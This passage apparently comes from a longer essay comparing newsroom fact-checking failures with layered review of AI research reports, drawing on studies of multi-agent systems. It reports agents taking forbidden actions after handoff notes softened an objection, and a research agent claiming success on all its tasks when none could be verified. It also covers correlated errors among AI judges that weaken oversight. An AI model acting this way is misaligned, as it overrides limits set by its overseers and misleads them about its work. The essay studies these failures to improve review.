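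*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to an objection when one agent hands work to another. In one example, a reviewer found that a document needed security approval before anyone could send it. The handoff note described the missing approval as a formality, and the next agent mentioned that it was missing but asked to send the document anyway. Among notes that left the problem for someone else to resolve later, 76.7 percent no longer presented it as a reason to stop. The next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8 percent of cases.

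Those rates don't show how often ordinary handoffs fail, because Sun and colleagues designed the notes to put pressure on the objections and told the next agent that it didn't have to stop for a mere caveat. They then added four details to the faulty notes: the instruction to stop, the missing condition, who could resolve it and what the agent could do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2 percent to zero. A fact-checker's objection to a main finding could include the same details, so that the next reviewer doesn't mistake it for a suggestion about wording.

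### Text that changes after a check

At *The Sacramento Bee*, software rewrote a finished story and attributed one woman's experience to another woman. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much damage models do when they edit the same document repeatedly. They used pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. A model might split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files back in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original.

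After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, the three best of 19 models had lost or corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly altered it, which a reader is less likely to notice. Sudden drops of at least ten points in a document's score accounted for about 80 percent of the total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, had such a drop within two edits in 6.5 percent of runs and within 20 edits in 38.1 percent. A check after the first two edits would usually have missed the worst damage.

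These changes were larger than a copy editor normally makes, and each model worked alone. GPT-4o kept 14.7 percent of the content after 20 edits, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5 percent, so newer models may well do better.

The study by Hirsch and colleagues gives more direct evidence about research reports. In MS-Agent, the reporter writes the draft and the orchestrator edits it. That editing introduced 52.6 percent of the errors in the final reports, and nearly all of these involved citations. The last edit therefore needs its own check, although the study doesn't show how often editing introduces errors into a fact-checked report, because nobody had fact-checked the drafts.

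### When nobody owns the result

Five rounds of editing failed to catch 26 faulty quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's book, perhaps because nobody was specifically assigned to check them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem that psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group may fail to deal with a danger because each expects someone else to do it.

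In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 each, that would bring the average cost for all 100 patients to at least $1,080. The agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

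The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, using the same model for every agent in each comparison. With Claude Mythos Preview, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a model's result on one task didn't reliably predict its result on the other.

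Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice its harmful results or try to fix them. Adjusting for these three behaviours removed 84 percent of the difference between the two. The link was much weaker in the news task, so diffusion of responsibility probably isn't the whole explanation.

More review didn't reliably help. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers who reviewed one another's work, and a manager who reviewed everything. They also tried telling the reviewers to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety document for the whole team. Naming a safety lead without the document helped less consistently.

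This supports the newsroom practice of giving one editor responsibility for the whole piece and the power to act on it. But the experiments covered only Claude models, and they measured how agents chose between conflicting goals. Nobody has shown that naming an accuracy lead would reduce factual errors in a deep research report. Researchers could test this by giving the same research questions to teams with and without an accuracy lead, then having people check the reports without knowing which team wrote them.

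### Warnings that nobody acts on

*Der Spiegel* received a reader's detailed warning about Relotius three years before his confession. AI agents ignore warnings too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them on question-answering tasks. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. No agent acted on that evidence in 88 percent of those cases, or about 60 of the 95 runs.

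An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error. The original fault typically appeared about 18 percent of the way through a run, leaving later agents plenty of time to build on it.

The sample, like the record of newsroom scandals, contains only failures. If an agent had heeded a warning and corrected the error, the run might have succeeded and never entered the study. The figures therefore show that failed teams often had the evidence they needed, but not that teams usually ignore it. A Claude model also did the annotation, so its misreadings may affect the results.

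### How the failures compare

| Newsroom failure | Evidence from AI agents | Does it recur? |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped check (*WIRED*) | Agents cited unopened pages and left checking tools unused | Yes |
| Author controls the evidence (Relotius) | Agents faithfully repeated an invented input | In another form, without deceit |
| Summary becomes a quotation (Poilievre) | Agents dropped citations and qualifications | In another form; false quotations unmeasured |
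| Many reviewers, none assigned to the problem (*The Future of Truth*) | Extra reviewers did not reliably help software teams | Yes in software; unmeasured for research reports |
| Unchecked supplier (reading list) | A research system passed on a search service's invented summary | Yes |
| Text changed after checking (Swalwell article) | Editing damaged documents and introduced citation errors | Yes, though not tested on fact-checked reports |
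| Out-of-date fact reused (Idaho brewery) | None of these studies tests it | Unmeasured |
| Ignored warning (*Der Spiegel*) | Failed teams often had contrary evidence that they didn't use | Yes |

A "yes" means researchers have observed the same kind of failure, not that it is equally common in both settings. Nobody has counted how often newsroom handoffs fail, and the AI studies use different tasks and definitions of error. Researchers could fairly easily make two of the missing measurements by comparing every quotation in a set of AI reports with the cited page, and by giving agents notes containing facts that had since changed.

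### What logs can show, and errors that newsrooms don't have

A developer can log every page, note and instruction that an agent receives, whereas a newsroom can't record everything that a reporter saw or an editor assumed. Such logs let Hirsch and colleagues trace a sentence back through several handoffs. A log can also preserve rejected material. The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) stores the evidence that its checker rejected as well as the evidence it accepted. *Der Spiegel* similarly marks corrections that its editorial staff didn't adopt, but the marks cover only changes that a checker proposed.

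Even a complete set of files may not explain where a number came from. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a program that tried to match the numbers in 99 AI-written papers with the files behind them. On average, it traced 76 and 63 percent of the numbers from two OpenAI agents, but only 8 to 17 percent from each of the other seven agents. The untraced numbers weren't necessarily wrong. Some were in the files, but the program couldn't match them because their sentences were too crowded. Others came from calculations the agent made while writing and never saved. A developer who wants a useful log has to make the agents save their calculations as well as their sources.

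Agents also make errors that would be very strange in a newspaper. MS-Agent's agents cite one another's notes by code, such as "Note: 02e74b", and the orchestrator is supposed to replace each code with the address of the original page. Sometimes it leaves the code in the final report, as if a newspaper had cited a page in the reporter's notebook. The note may contain good evidence, but the reader can't open it. Software can easily catch this error by searching for the codes before anyone sees the report.

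In another kind of failure, the system issues a final answer that none of the agents wrote. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs by one team of agents and found that 26 had ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, after which the surrounding software produced an answer itself. The original labellers had mostly attributed these failures to another agent. A reviewer would have needed the software's error log as well as the agents' messages to find the real cause.

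## How much each added reviewer is worth

George Johnson's comparison of reviewers to a series of nets is easy to turn into arithmetic. Call the share of errors that a reviewer fails to notice the miss rate. If the reviewers are independent, an error that has slipped past one is no more likely than any other to slip past the next. The share of errors that survives is then the product of the miss rates:

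> surviving share = m₁ × m₂ × m₃

Suppose an AI report makes 200 claims and 20 of them are wrong. The first reviewer misses 30 percent of errors, the second 50 percent and the third 40 percent. Together they miss 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06, or 6 percent, so an average of 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 errors remain. This assumes that someone corrects every error the reviewers find.

Each reviewer removes fewer errors than the one before, even in this ideal case. The first removes 14, the second 3 and the third 1.8. The order changes how many errors each reviewer removes but not the total. If the second reviewer had gone first, they would have removed 10.

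### When all the reviewers have the same blind spot

Now suppose that a fifth of the errors are ones no reviewer can catch, perhaps because all three trust the same mistaken source. Each reviewer's overall miss rate stays the same, so testing the reviewers one at a time would reveal no difference.

All three miss the four invisible errors, so they must do better than their averages on the other 16. If v is the share of visible errors that a reviewer misses, then:

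> m = 0.2 + 0.8 × v, which gives v = (m − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

The first reviewer misses a share v = (0.3 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 0.125 of the visible errors. For the second reviewer v is 0.375, and for the third it is 0.25. All three miss 0.125 × 0.375 × 0.25 = 0.0117 of the visible errors, or about 0.19 of the 16. Adding the four invisible errors leaves about 4.2 undetected, three and a half times as many as before.

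| Errors left after | Independent reviewers | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer (misses 30%) | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second reviewer (misses 50%) | 3.0 | 4.75 |
| Third reviewer (misses 40%) | 1.2 | 4.19 |
| Fourth reviewer, just like the third | 0.48 | 4.05 |

With the blind spot, the fourth reviewer removes 0.14 errors per report, or about one error in every seven reports. A hundred more reviewers of the same kind would still leave four errors per report. Even a poor reviewer without the blind spot, who missed 70 percent of errors of every kind, would cut the 4.19 remaining errors to 2.93, removing nine times as many as the fourth reviewer in the table.

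The reviewers can't discover the blind spot by comparing their lists. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by making two catches and counting how many animals appear in both, and the same method can estimate how many errors a text contains. If one reviewer finds 14 errors, another finds 10 and 7 are on both lists, the estimate is 14 × 10 ÷ 7 = 20. But if neither reviewer can see four of those 20 errors, the lists would share 8.75 errors on average, and the estimate would fall to 16, which leaves those four out. The larger overlap also makes the reviewers look more thorough than they are.

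### False alarms add up too

Reviewers also flag correct claims. If each of the three wrongly flags 5 percent of the 180 correct claims, each raises nine false alarms. If the false alarms are independent, a correct claim has a 0.95³ = 0.857 chance of getting past all three without a flag, so about 180 × (1 − 0.857) = 26 correct claims get at least one flag. Dismissing them takes more than six hours at 15 minutes each.

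The fourth reviewer would add nearly eight more false alarms. With the blind spot, that is about 55 false alarms for every extra error caught. False alarms can also introduce errors, because writers sometimes accept a mistaken correction. If the writer wrongly changed one in twenty of the 26 wrongly flagged claims, the report would gain 1.3 errors, slightly more than three independent reviewers would miss.

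Acting only when two of the three reviewers flag a claim cuts false alarms to about 1.3, but even with independent reviewers, 35 percent of the errors remain. That is seven errors, one more than the first reviewer alone would miss.

Stricter instructions can also make a reviewer reject more correct work. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), the researchers tuned prompts to find errors, and those prompts rejected up to 37.3 percent of correct proofs. A reviewer with that rate would flag about 67 of the 180 correct claims. The researchers had to search again for a combination of prompts that still found errors but accepted more of the correct proofs.

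### How often language models make the same mistakes

Many developers use one model to check another, so it matters whether models fail on the same claims. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33 percent of the time. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed.

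Models can make the same apparent errors without reasoning similarly, because some questions have a tempting wrong answer and some answer keys contain mistakes. Mistakes in the key make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors because it makes few real ones.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct, without seeing the right answers. They measured the similarity of models' mistakes with a statistic that has the same form as the kappa used for fact-checkers and allows for the fact that two accurate models will often agree because both are right. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen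 model and 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice version of the test and Llama had scored 51 percent. The researchers also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

Studies from 2026 mostly agree. The one closest to two reviewers reading the same report is by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, who had 15 openly available models judge whether fixed statements were true. They give a formula for the share of false claims that two checkers both accept:

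> both miss = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Here r is the correlation between the checkers' misses. It is 0 when they are independent and higher when they tend to miss the same claims. In the blind-spot example, the first two reviewers both miss 23.75 percent of the errors, compared with 15 percent if they were independent. That makes r about 0.38 for this pair, and the average over all three pairs is 0.39.

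A common suggestion is to pair models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both checkers accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. In another, the share rose slightly. The gain was so small because much of the overlap comes from the formula's first term, which depends only on how accurate the checkers are. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so testing a particular pair on claims with known answers is a better guide than knowing which companies made the models. These results come from programs that read the models' internal activity and were more accurate than the models' own answers. Even so, the second checker's disagreement exposed only about two-fifths of the better checker's errors.

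Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the method doesn't detect the shared error.

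### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. This is close to what a citation checker does when it compares a claim with a source. The right answer for each of 1,000 sentence pairs was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39, the same as in the blind-spot example, so an invisible fifth isn't an extreme assumption. (Kohli's figure covers every kind of wrong verdict, including false alarms.)

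Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

> effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With k = 9 judges, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Five judges already give nearly 2, and adding more similar judges could never raise the total above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

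Simulated panels of ten people were worth four to six votes. The comparison probably favors people, because their majority view defined the right answer.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of reviewers don't determine how often a whole panel fails. Suppose errors come in four equally common types and three reviewers each miss half of them. In one case, all three miss the first type, and each also misses a different one of the other types. In another, everyone catches the first type, and a different pair of reviewers misses each of the other three. The correlation between any two reviewers is zero in both cases, but a quarter of the errors get past all three reviewers in the first case and none do in the second.

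Chen therefore counted the questions that every model failed. All 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. The rate expected from the pairwise correlations was a little over 2 percent. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

The form of the question mattered even more. Chen found that at least one model answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions correctly. When the models had to answer 79 of these questions in their own words, there were 10 that every model got wrong. A model can pick the right option by luck. A checker that only has to say "supported" or "unsupported" can also be right by luck, which is a reason to make it quote the evidence for its verdict.

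Voting doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting gave no way to tell which one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an even stronger overlap on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate, where thirty answers from different small models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

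### Giving one model several roles

Developers can also give copies of the same model different instructions. Eze (2026), in *Beyond Self-Critique*, built a system that checks a research hypothesis against the abstracts of published papers, using DeepSeek-R1-32B for every role. The Advocate looks for evidence supporting each claim and the Skeptic looks for flaws, and neither sees the other's text. An Arbitrator then marks the claim as supported, contested, refuted or unknown. If the Advocate's and Skeptic's responses are too similar, the system runs both again and tells each not to repeat the other.

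Eze compared this system with four simpler arrangements on 40 hypotheses about language models, for a total of 200 runs. Software scored how similar the Advocate's claims were to the Skeptic's. The score averaged 0.852, clearly lower than the average of 0.918 when the two roles had the same instructions. But it was still slightly above 0.85, the limit beyond which the system treats a score as a sign that the roles have merged.

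The new system marked 22.0 percent of claims as contested, compared with 15.4 percent for the debate with identical instructions. But a single model criticising its own work in one pass marked 20.1 percent, so most of that effect may not require a debate. Eze also found that a separate program judged 21.7 percent of the new system's evidence to be hallucinated, compared with 25.9 percent of the single critic's, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61).

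The system stops debating once its verdicts settle, which cut model calls from about 20 to 8 per run compared with a fixed three rounds. But in 77.5 percent of runs, it stopped while more than 30 percent of the claims were still unresolved. Later rounds in this test had little new information to use, because every question to the researcher got the reply that there was no additional context.

None of this shows how many errors the roles caught, because the hypotheses had no agreed verdicts to compare with. Two copies of a model can word their arguments differently and still make the same mistake. Eze names a panel of different models as an important alternative but didn't test one.

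### How reviewers come to depend on one another

Reviewers who have little in common can still miss the same errors because of how they work together. The political scientist Scott Sagan described the general problem in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, but Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure.

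Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces much of the argument. An added part can bring down the parts it is supposed to back up. A spare jet engine may keep a plane in the air, but it may also catch fire and destroy the others, and Boeing decided that two engines would be safer than three on its 777. People can also put in less effort because they expect someone else to make up for it. Engineers' calculations tend to overlook this, since engines don't slacken when they have backups. And people may take bigger risks because they trust the backup.

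Sagan's example of the last danger is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals, and the cold stiffened both. Four managers at the rocket's manufacturer first wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. Other accounts blame pressure to launch or NASA's routines for accepting risk, so the case illustrates Sagan's argument but doesn't prove it.

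A modest drop in each reviewer's care can cancel the benefit of adding another reviewer. Suppose a fourth reviewer, who misses 40 percent of errors, joins the three independent reviewers from the earlier example. If knowing about the others makes each of the four miss about 26 percent more errors than before (a miss rate of 30 percent becomes 38 percent), the four together leave 1.2 errors, the same as the original three. Agents can behave similarly, as they did in the sepsis experiment.

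Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft. It crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. One crash can't show that fewer reviewers would have done better. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. But those results depend on the simulation's assumptions and don't show how often reviewers slacken in practice.

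### What hospitals have learned from double-checking

Hospitals offer more direct evidence, because many require two nurses to check a drug before giving it to a patient. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), nurses cared for a simulated patient, and those who checked in pairs found more errors than those who checked alone.

Results from real wards are less encouraging. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Most double-checks were "primed", meaning that the first nurse told the second something that could influence the check, such as the dose the first nurse had worked out. Primed checks were no better than single checks at preventing errors or making them less serious. This wasn't a randomised trial, and nurses may have been more likely to double-check the riskier drugs,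 which could hide a benefit.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one nurse and 2.12 with two. If the conditions were otherwise alike, the second nurse stopped about 29 percent of the errors that one nurse would have let through. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients.

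The evidence on double-checking is weak overall. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies of very uneven quality, only three of them randomised. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, a review of this research found too little evidence to say that double-checking lowers error rates. Most studies hadn't established whether the two checks were independent.

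Staff may also skip most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check steps. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons, and warns that a completed record doesn't mean the second nurse checked independently. Similarly, "reviewed by three people" on a report doesn't mean all three checked it independently.

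The clearest lesson for anyone reviewing an AI report is that a second reviewer may miss more errors when primed by seeing which claims the first one approved. Suppose the second reviewer in the example accepts 40 percent of the first reviewer's approvals without checking them, and checks the rest as well as before. They would then miss 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70 percent of the remaining errors instead of 50 percent, leaving 4.2 errors after the first two reviews instead of 3. Hiding the first reviewer's marks until the second has finished would prevent this, though the two would repeat some work.

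Hiding one reviewer's marks from the other doesn't help if both rely on the same bad evidence. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from at least two different sources, such as a prescription and the label on a drip bag. Two nurses who compare that label with a mistaken prescription will agree even if they work independently. *Der Spiegel* had this problem with evidence that Claas Relotius supplied himself.

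### Different tasks, evidence and tools

*On Diversity, and the Elusiveness of Independence* points out that we ask other people to check our work because they differ from us. Supporters of layered review can therefore reply that most of these studies gave every model the same task and information. In a newsroom, by contrast, the checker phones the people in a story and the editor asks whether the argument holds together.

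Reviewers with different tasks can catch even more errors than independent reviewers with the same miss rate. Suppose that the 20 errors divide equally into wrong figures, misread sources and overstated conclusions, and that each of three reviewers catches 90 percent of one kind and nothing else. Each reviewer then misses 70 percent of all errors. Three independent reviewers with that miss rate would leave 20 × 0.7³ ≈ 6.9 errors, but the specialists leave only two. This result depends on every kind of error being assigned to someone. If four of the 20 errors were faulty quotations and nobody checked quotations, the specialists would leave 4 + (16 × 0.1) = 5.6 errors.

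Some measurements support the reply. *Theoria* (2026) compared a method that checks a solution step by step with two AI judges that read the whole solution. At least one of the three erred on fifteen problems, but all three erred on only two. For any two methods, the share of their combined errors that both made was between 0.14 and 0.36. This overlap is low, but higher than it would be if the errors were independent. Two independent methods that each failed on 3 percent of problems would have an overlap of about 0.015.

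Chen's results show that variety helps only if the reviewers are about equally good. When three different models had similar accuracy, combining their answers beat combining three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When Chen combined models regardless of quality, a majority vote of three scored about 10 points below its best member on hard questions, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Outvoting is less of a problem when any one reviewer can raise an objection, though a weak reviewer will still raise false alarms.

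Giving reviewers different evidence had a stronger effect in the one direct test, described earlier. Models in that test repeated a misled agent's error almost every time unless they also had the original record. Combining different tools helped with invented references, where a rule-based program followed by a model did better than either alone. Neither result covers a full research report, and none of these studies had a citation checker, a subject specialist and an editor all review the same report.

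Researchers could fill that gap by planting errors in a set of reports, having each reviewer work alone, and recording who caught which error. A reviewer's value would be the share they caught of the errors that everyone else missed, weighed against the false alarms they added. Some of the planted errors would need to originate in the cited sources. If the researchers only altered dates and figures, the test would contain few errors that all the reviewers were likely to miss, and the panel would look better than it is.

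## How a layered review of one AI research report would run

Some AI research systems already include parts of a layered review, such as the separate citation agent in Claude Research. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, that agent starts after the lead agent decides the system has searched enough, and goes through the documents and the report to find where each citation belongs. Unlike a magazine writer, who annotates a draft with the sources its sentences came from, the citation agent looks for sources to match existing sentences, so it could attach the closest page it finds to a sentence that nothing supports.

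Anthropic has a model score its system's results for factual accuracy and source quality, The Decoder reports. It also uses human testers, who noticed that early agents kept choosing content farms (sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in searches) over academic papers, according to a passage of Anthropic's post quoted in *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025). The company added advice on source quality to the agents' instructions, which helped.

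*Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) describes a system that accepts a link in its output only if it matches a page the system retrieved and opened. This rule would catch one error described in *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), in which a report gave the right price for Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, $35 billion, but cited a page that had never existed. It would miss another, in which a report said a competition investigation into Amazon closed in February 2024 but cited a real British government page that gave the closing date as 3 November. Between 10 and 20 percent of the claims in that study's reports could not be confirmed from their citations.

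### Reviewing agents and expert checks

In Microsoft's Researcher tool, a layer based on Anthropic's Claude reviews what OpenAI's GPT has written, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program*. The reviewer looks at the sources, the completeness of the report and the evidence for each key claim, then produces an improved version. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), on Microsoft's blog, describes a test on 100 research tasks. Adding the reviewer raised the score for factual accuracy by 2.58 points, less than the gains for breadth and depth of analysis (3.33) and for presentation (3.04). OpenAI, which supplied the drafting model, also supplied the grader, GPT-5.2. Because the reviewer rewrites the report, the new wording also needs checking.

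Google's Co-Scientist proposes scientific hypotheses and spends most of its computation verifying them, according to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026). One agent acts as a peer reviewer, and another ranks the hypotheses through simulated debates. All the agents are based on Gemini, so they may share blind spots.

Laboratory tests are a more independent check because their results don't depend on any model's opinion. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes an example. Gary Peltz of Stanford picked two existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped and two of Co-Scientist's did. Five drugs are too few to give an accuracy rate. The article also warns that in most disciplines the gap between proposing ideas and validating them is widening.

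The most useful accuracy figures come from *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a system of the same name that analyses a dataset and searches the literature for up to 12 hours before writing its reports. Expert scientists assessed 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers that the system had cited, so they had to run their own analysis or find their own sources. They judged 79.4 percent of the statements accurate. The rate was 85.5 percent for statements based on data analysis, 82.1 percent for those based on the literature and 57.9 percent for those that interpreted the two together.

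Those percentages imply 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. With only 19 interpretive statements, the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four-fifths. Still, the result fits what Singha Roy and colleagues found about main conclusions.

### The verification gap

Outsiders can rarely repeat such checks in full. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that carry out at least one stage of research on their own, and examines what the developers of 24 of them released. Twenty published their code, but only nine published execution traces, which record what the system did at each step, or the random seeds needed to repeat a run. The paper calls the difference between producing research and letting others verify it the verification gap.

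Nine of the 24 systems used their results to decide what to do next. An outside measurement guided that decision in only one of them, a materials-search system that predates language models. The others mostly relied on an internal score or a benchmark. The survey also cites an audit called EviBound, in which a research agent reported success on all eight of its tasks although nobody could verify any of them. The agent stopped making unverifiable claims only when the developers built in checks that it had to pass.

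The survey is small and covers mainly AI research. One person did most of the classification. A second, working only from abstracts, agreed on 90 percent of the judgements about released material but only half of those about how autonomous a system was, so the counts of released code and traces are the most reliable part. These counts may still overstate the gap inside companies, since a developer can keep traces without publishing them.

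### Checking a report with 200 claims

The school district's report on air purifiers can serve as an example, with more invented figures. Suppose it makes 200 claims and 40 are faulty, which is about the rate the scientists found in the Kosmos reports. The review described here is a proposal, and nobody has tested the whole sequence. Its roles, though not their order, come from the newsrooms that Juneja and Mitra studied.

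The editor is the official who will recommend for or against the purchase. Before the review starts, the editor saves the report, the pages it cites and any logs the system provides. The editor also marks the claims the recommendation depends on.

A program then checks all 200 claims. If it does as well as the GPT-4.1 version of Huang and colleagues' program, it flags about 30 of the 40 faulty claims and 19 of the 160 sound ones, for about $232. The program should also check the sources against the original request. *CompareDR* (2026) describes a report that cited an article from September 2024, although the task called for research from before May 2024. But automated checks in the same study sometimes confused publication years or marked a report down because a source was inaccessible. In the district's review, the program therefore puts pages it can't open on a separate list for a person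 to look up.

The checker gets the 49 flagged claims and 20 important ones that the program passed, and takes them in order of expected loss per minute of checking. One of the 20 is the claim that purifiers cut pupil absence by a fifth, which the program passed because it matches the news article the report cites. The checker reads the trial itself and finds that the fall was only in absence for respiratory illness.

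Suppose the checker confirms 27 of the 30 flagged errors and finds two of the three errors among the important claims. That brings the total caught to 29 and leaves 11 in the report. The checker shouldn't do all this in one sitting. In a pilot for their study, Huang and colleagues found that people concentrated well on the first several claims but did worse as the session went on.

### Signing off or returning the report

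The editor reads the corrected report alongside the checker's evidence and asks whether the recommendation follows from it. It doesn't, because the absence trial took place in a city full of wildfire smoke. The editor returns the report to the analyst who ran the system and asks for trials from places more like the district. The report described the trial correctly, so this correction doesn't change the number of faulty claims, but it may be the most valuable one in the review.

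Next, an outside reviewer who knows the subject receives the 20 important claims that the program passed and 10 flagged claims that the checker decided were fine. The reviewer sees the claims and their sources but none of the earlier verdicts. In the pilot, second annotators working even slightly outside their speciality often deferred to the first, which increased agreement but not accuracy.

Once the outside reviewer has recorded a verdict on each claim, the editor reveals the checker's verdicts and evidence, and the two reviewers discuss any differences. This keeps the first judgement independent while letting each reviewer learn from the other's evidence. Suppose this stage exposes two more errors, leaving nine.

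Meanwhile, the checker has noticed that four of the errors present a purifier's performance in a sealed test chamber as its performance in a classroom. A sensible rule would be to refer any kind of error to an investigator once it has appeared three times. The investigator lists all 18 claims that rely on a manufacturer's web page and finds six more errors of the same kind. The program had passed them because the manufacturers' pages contained the same mistake. The logs show that shops and manufacturers came first in the search results, so the analyst can tell the system to look for independent tests next time.

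Three errors now remain.

### The record that travels with each claim

Each reviewer needs to know what the others did, or at least what text they were looking at. A short record attached to every claim would hold this information. For the absence claim, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Purifiers cut pupil absence by a fifth" | Agents dropping qualifications as they pass a claim on |
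| Source passage | The trial's sentence on absence for respiratory illness, with its page and date | A real link to an article that doesn't contain the claim; an out-of-date fact, as in the Idaho brewery list |
| Quotation or summary | Summary | The false Poilievre quotation |
| Who checked it, against what | The checker, against the published trial | Relotius supplying his own evidence; a reading list that nobody had checked |
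| Edits since | "Absence" changed to "absence for respiratory illness"; new wording checked | Software rewriting the Swalwell article |

The fourth field has to name the document. "Checked" could mean that someone read the trial itself or only the news article about it, and for this claim the two sources lead to different verdicts. If a reviewer objects to a claim, the entry should also give the reason and the person who can clear it.

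Software could fill in most of the record and enforce two rules. First, any change to a claim's wording would return it to "unchecked" until someone compared the new sentence with the passage. Second, the fourth field would stay hidden from the outside reviewer until they had entered a verdict.

The source passage is harder to record if the system doesn't save what its agents read, because someone then has to search the cited page for it, and the page may have changed.

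### How long the review takes

The hours below rest on assumed times for each claim:

| Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Editor saves the files and marks the key claims | | 1 |
| Analyst runs the program and finds missing pages | | 1 |
| Checker opens the sources | 49 claims at 10 minutes, 20 at 30 minutes | 18 |
| Editor reads the report | Two readings | 4 |
| Outside reviewer | 30 claims at 20 minutes | 10 |
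| Investigator | 18 claims and the logs | 4 |
| Corrections and rechecks | 37 claims at 5 minutes | 3 |
| Final random sample | 60 claims at 15 minutes | 15 |
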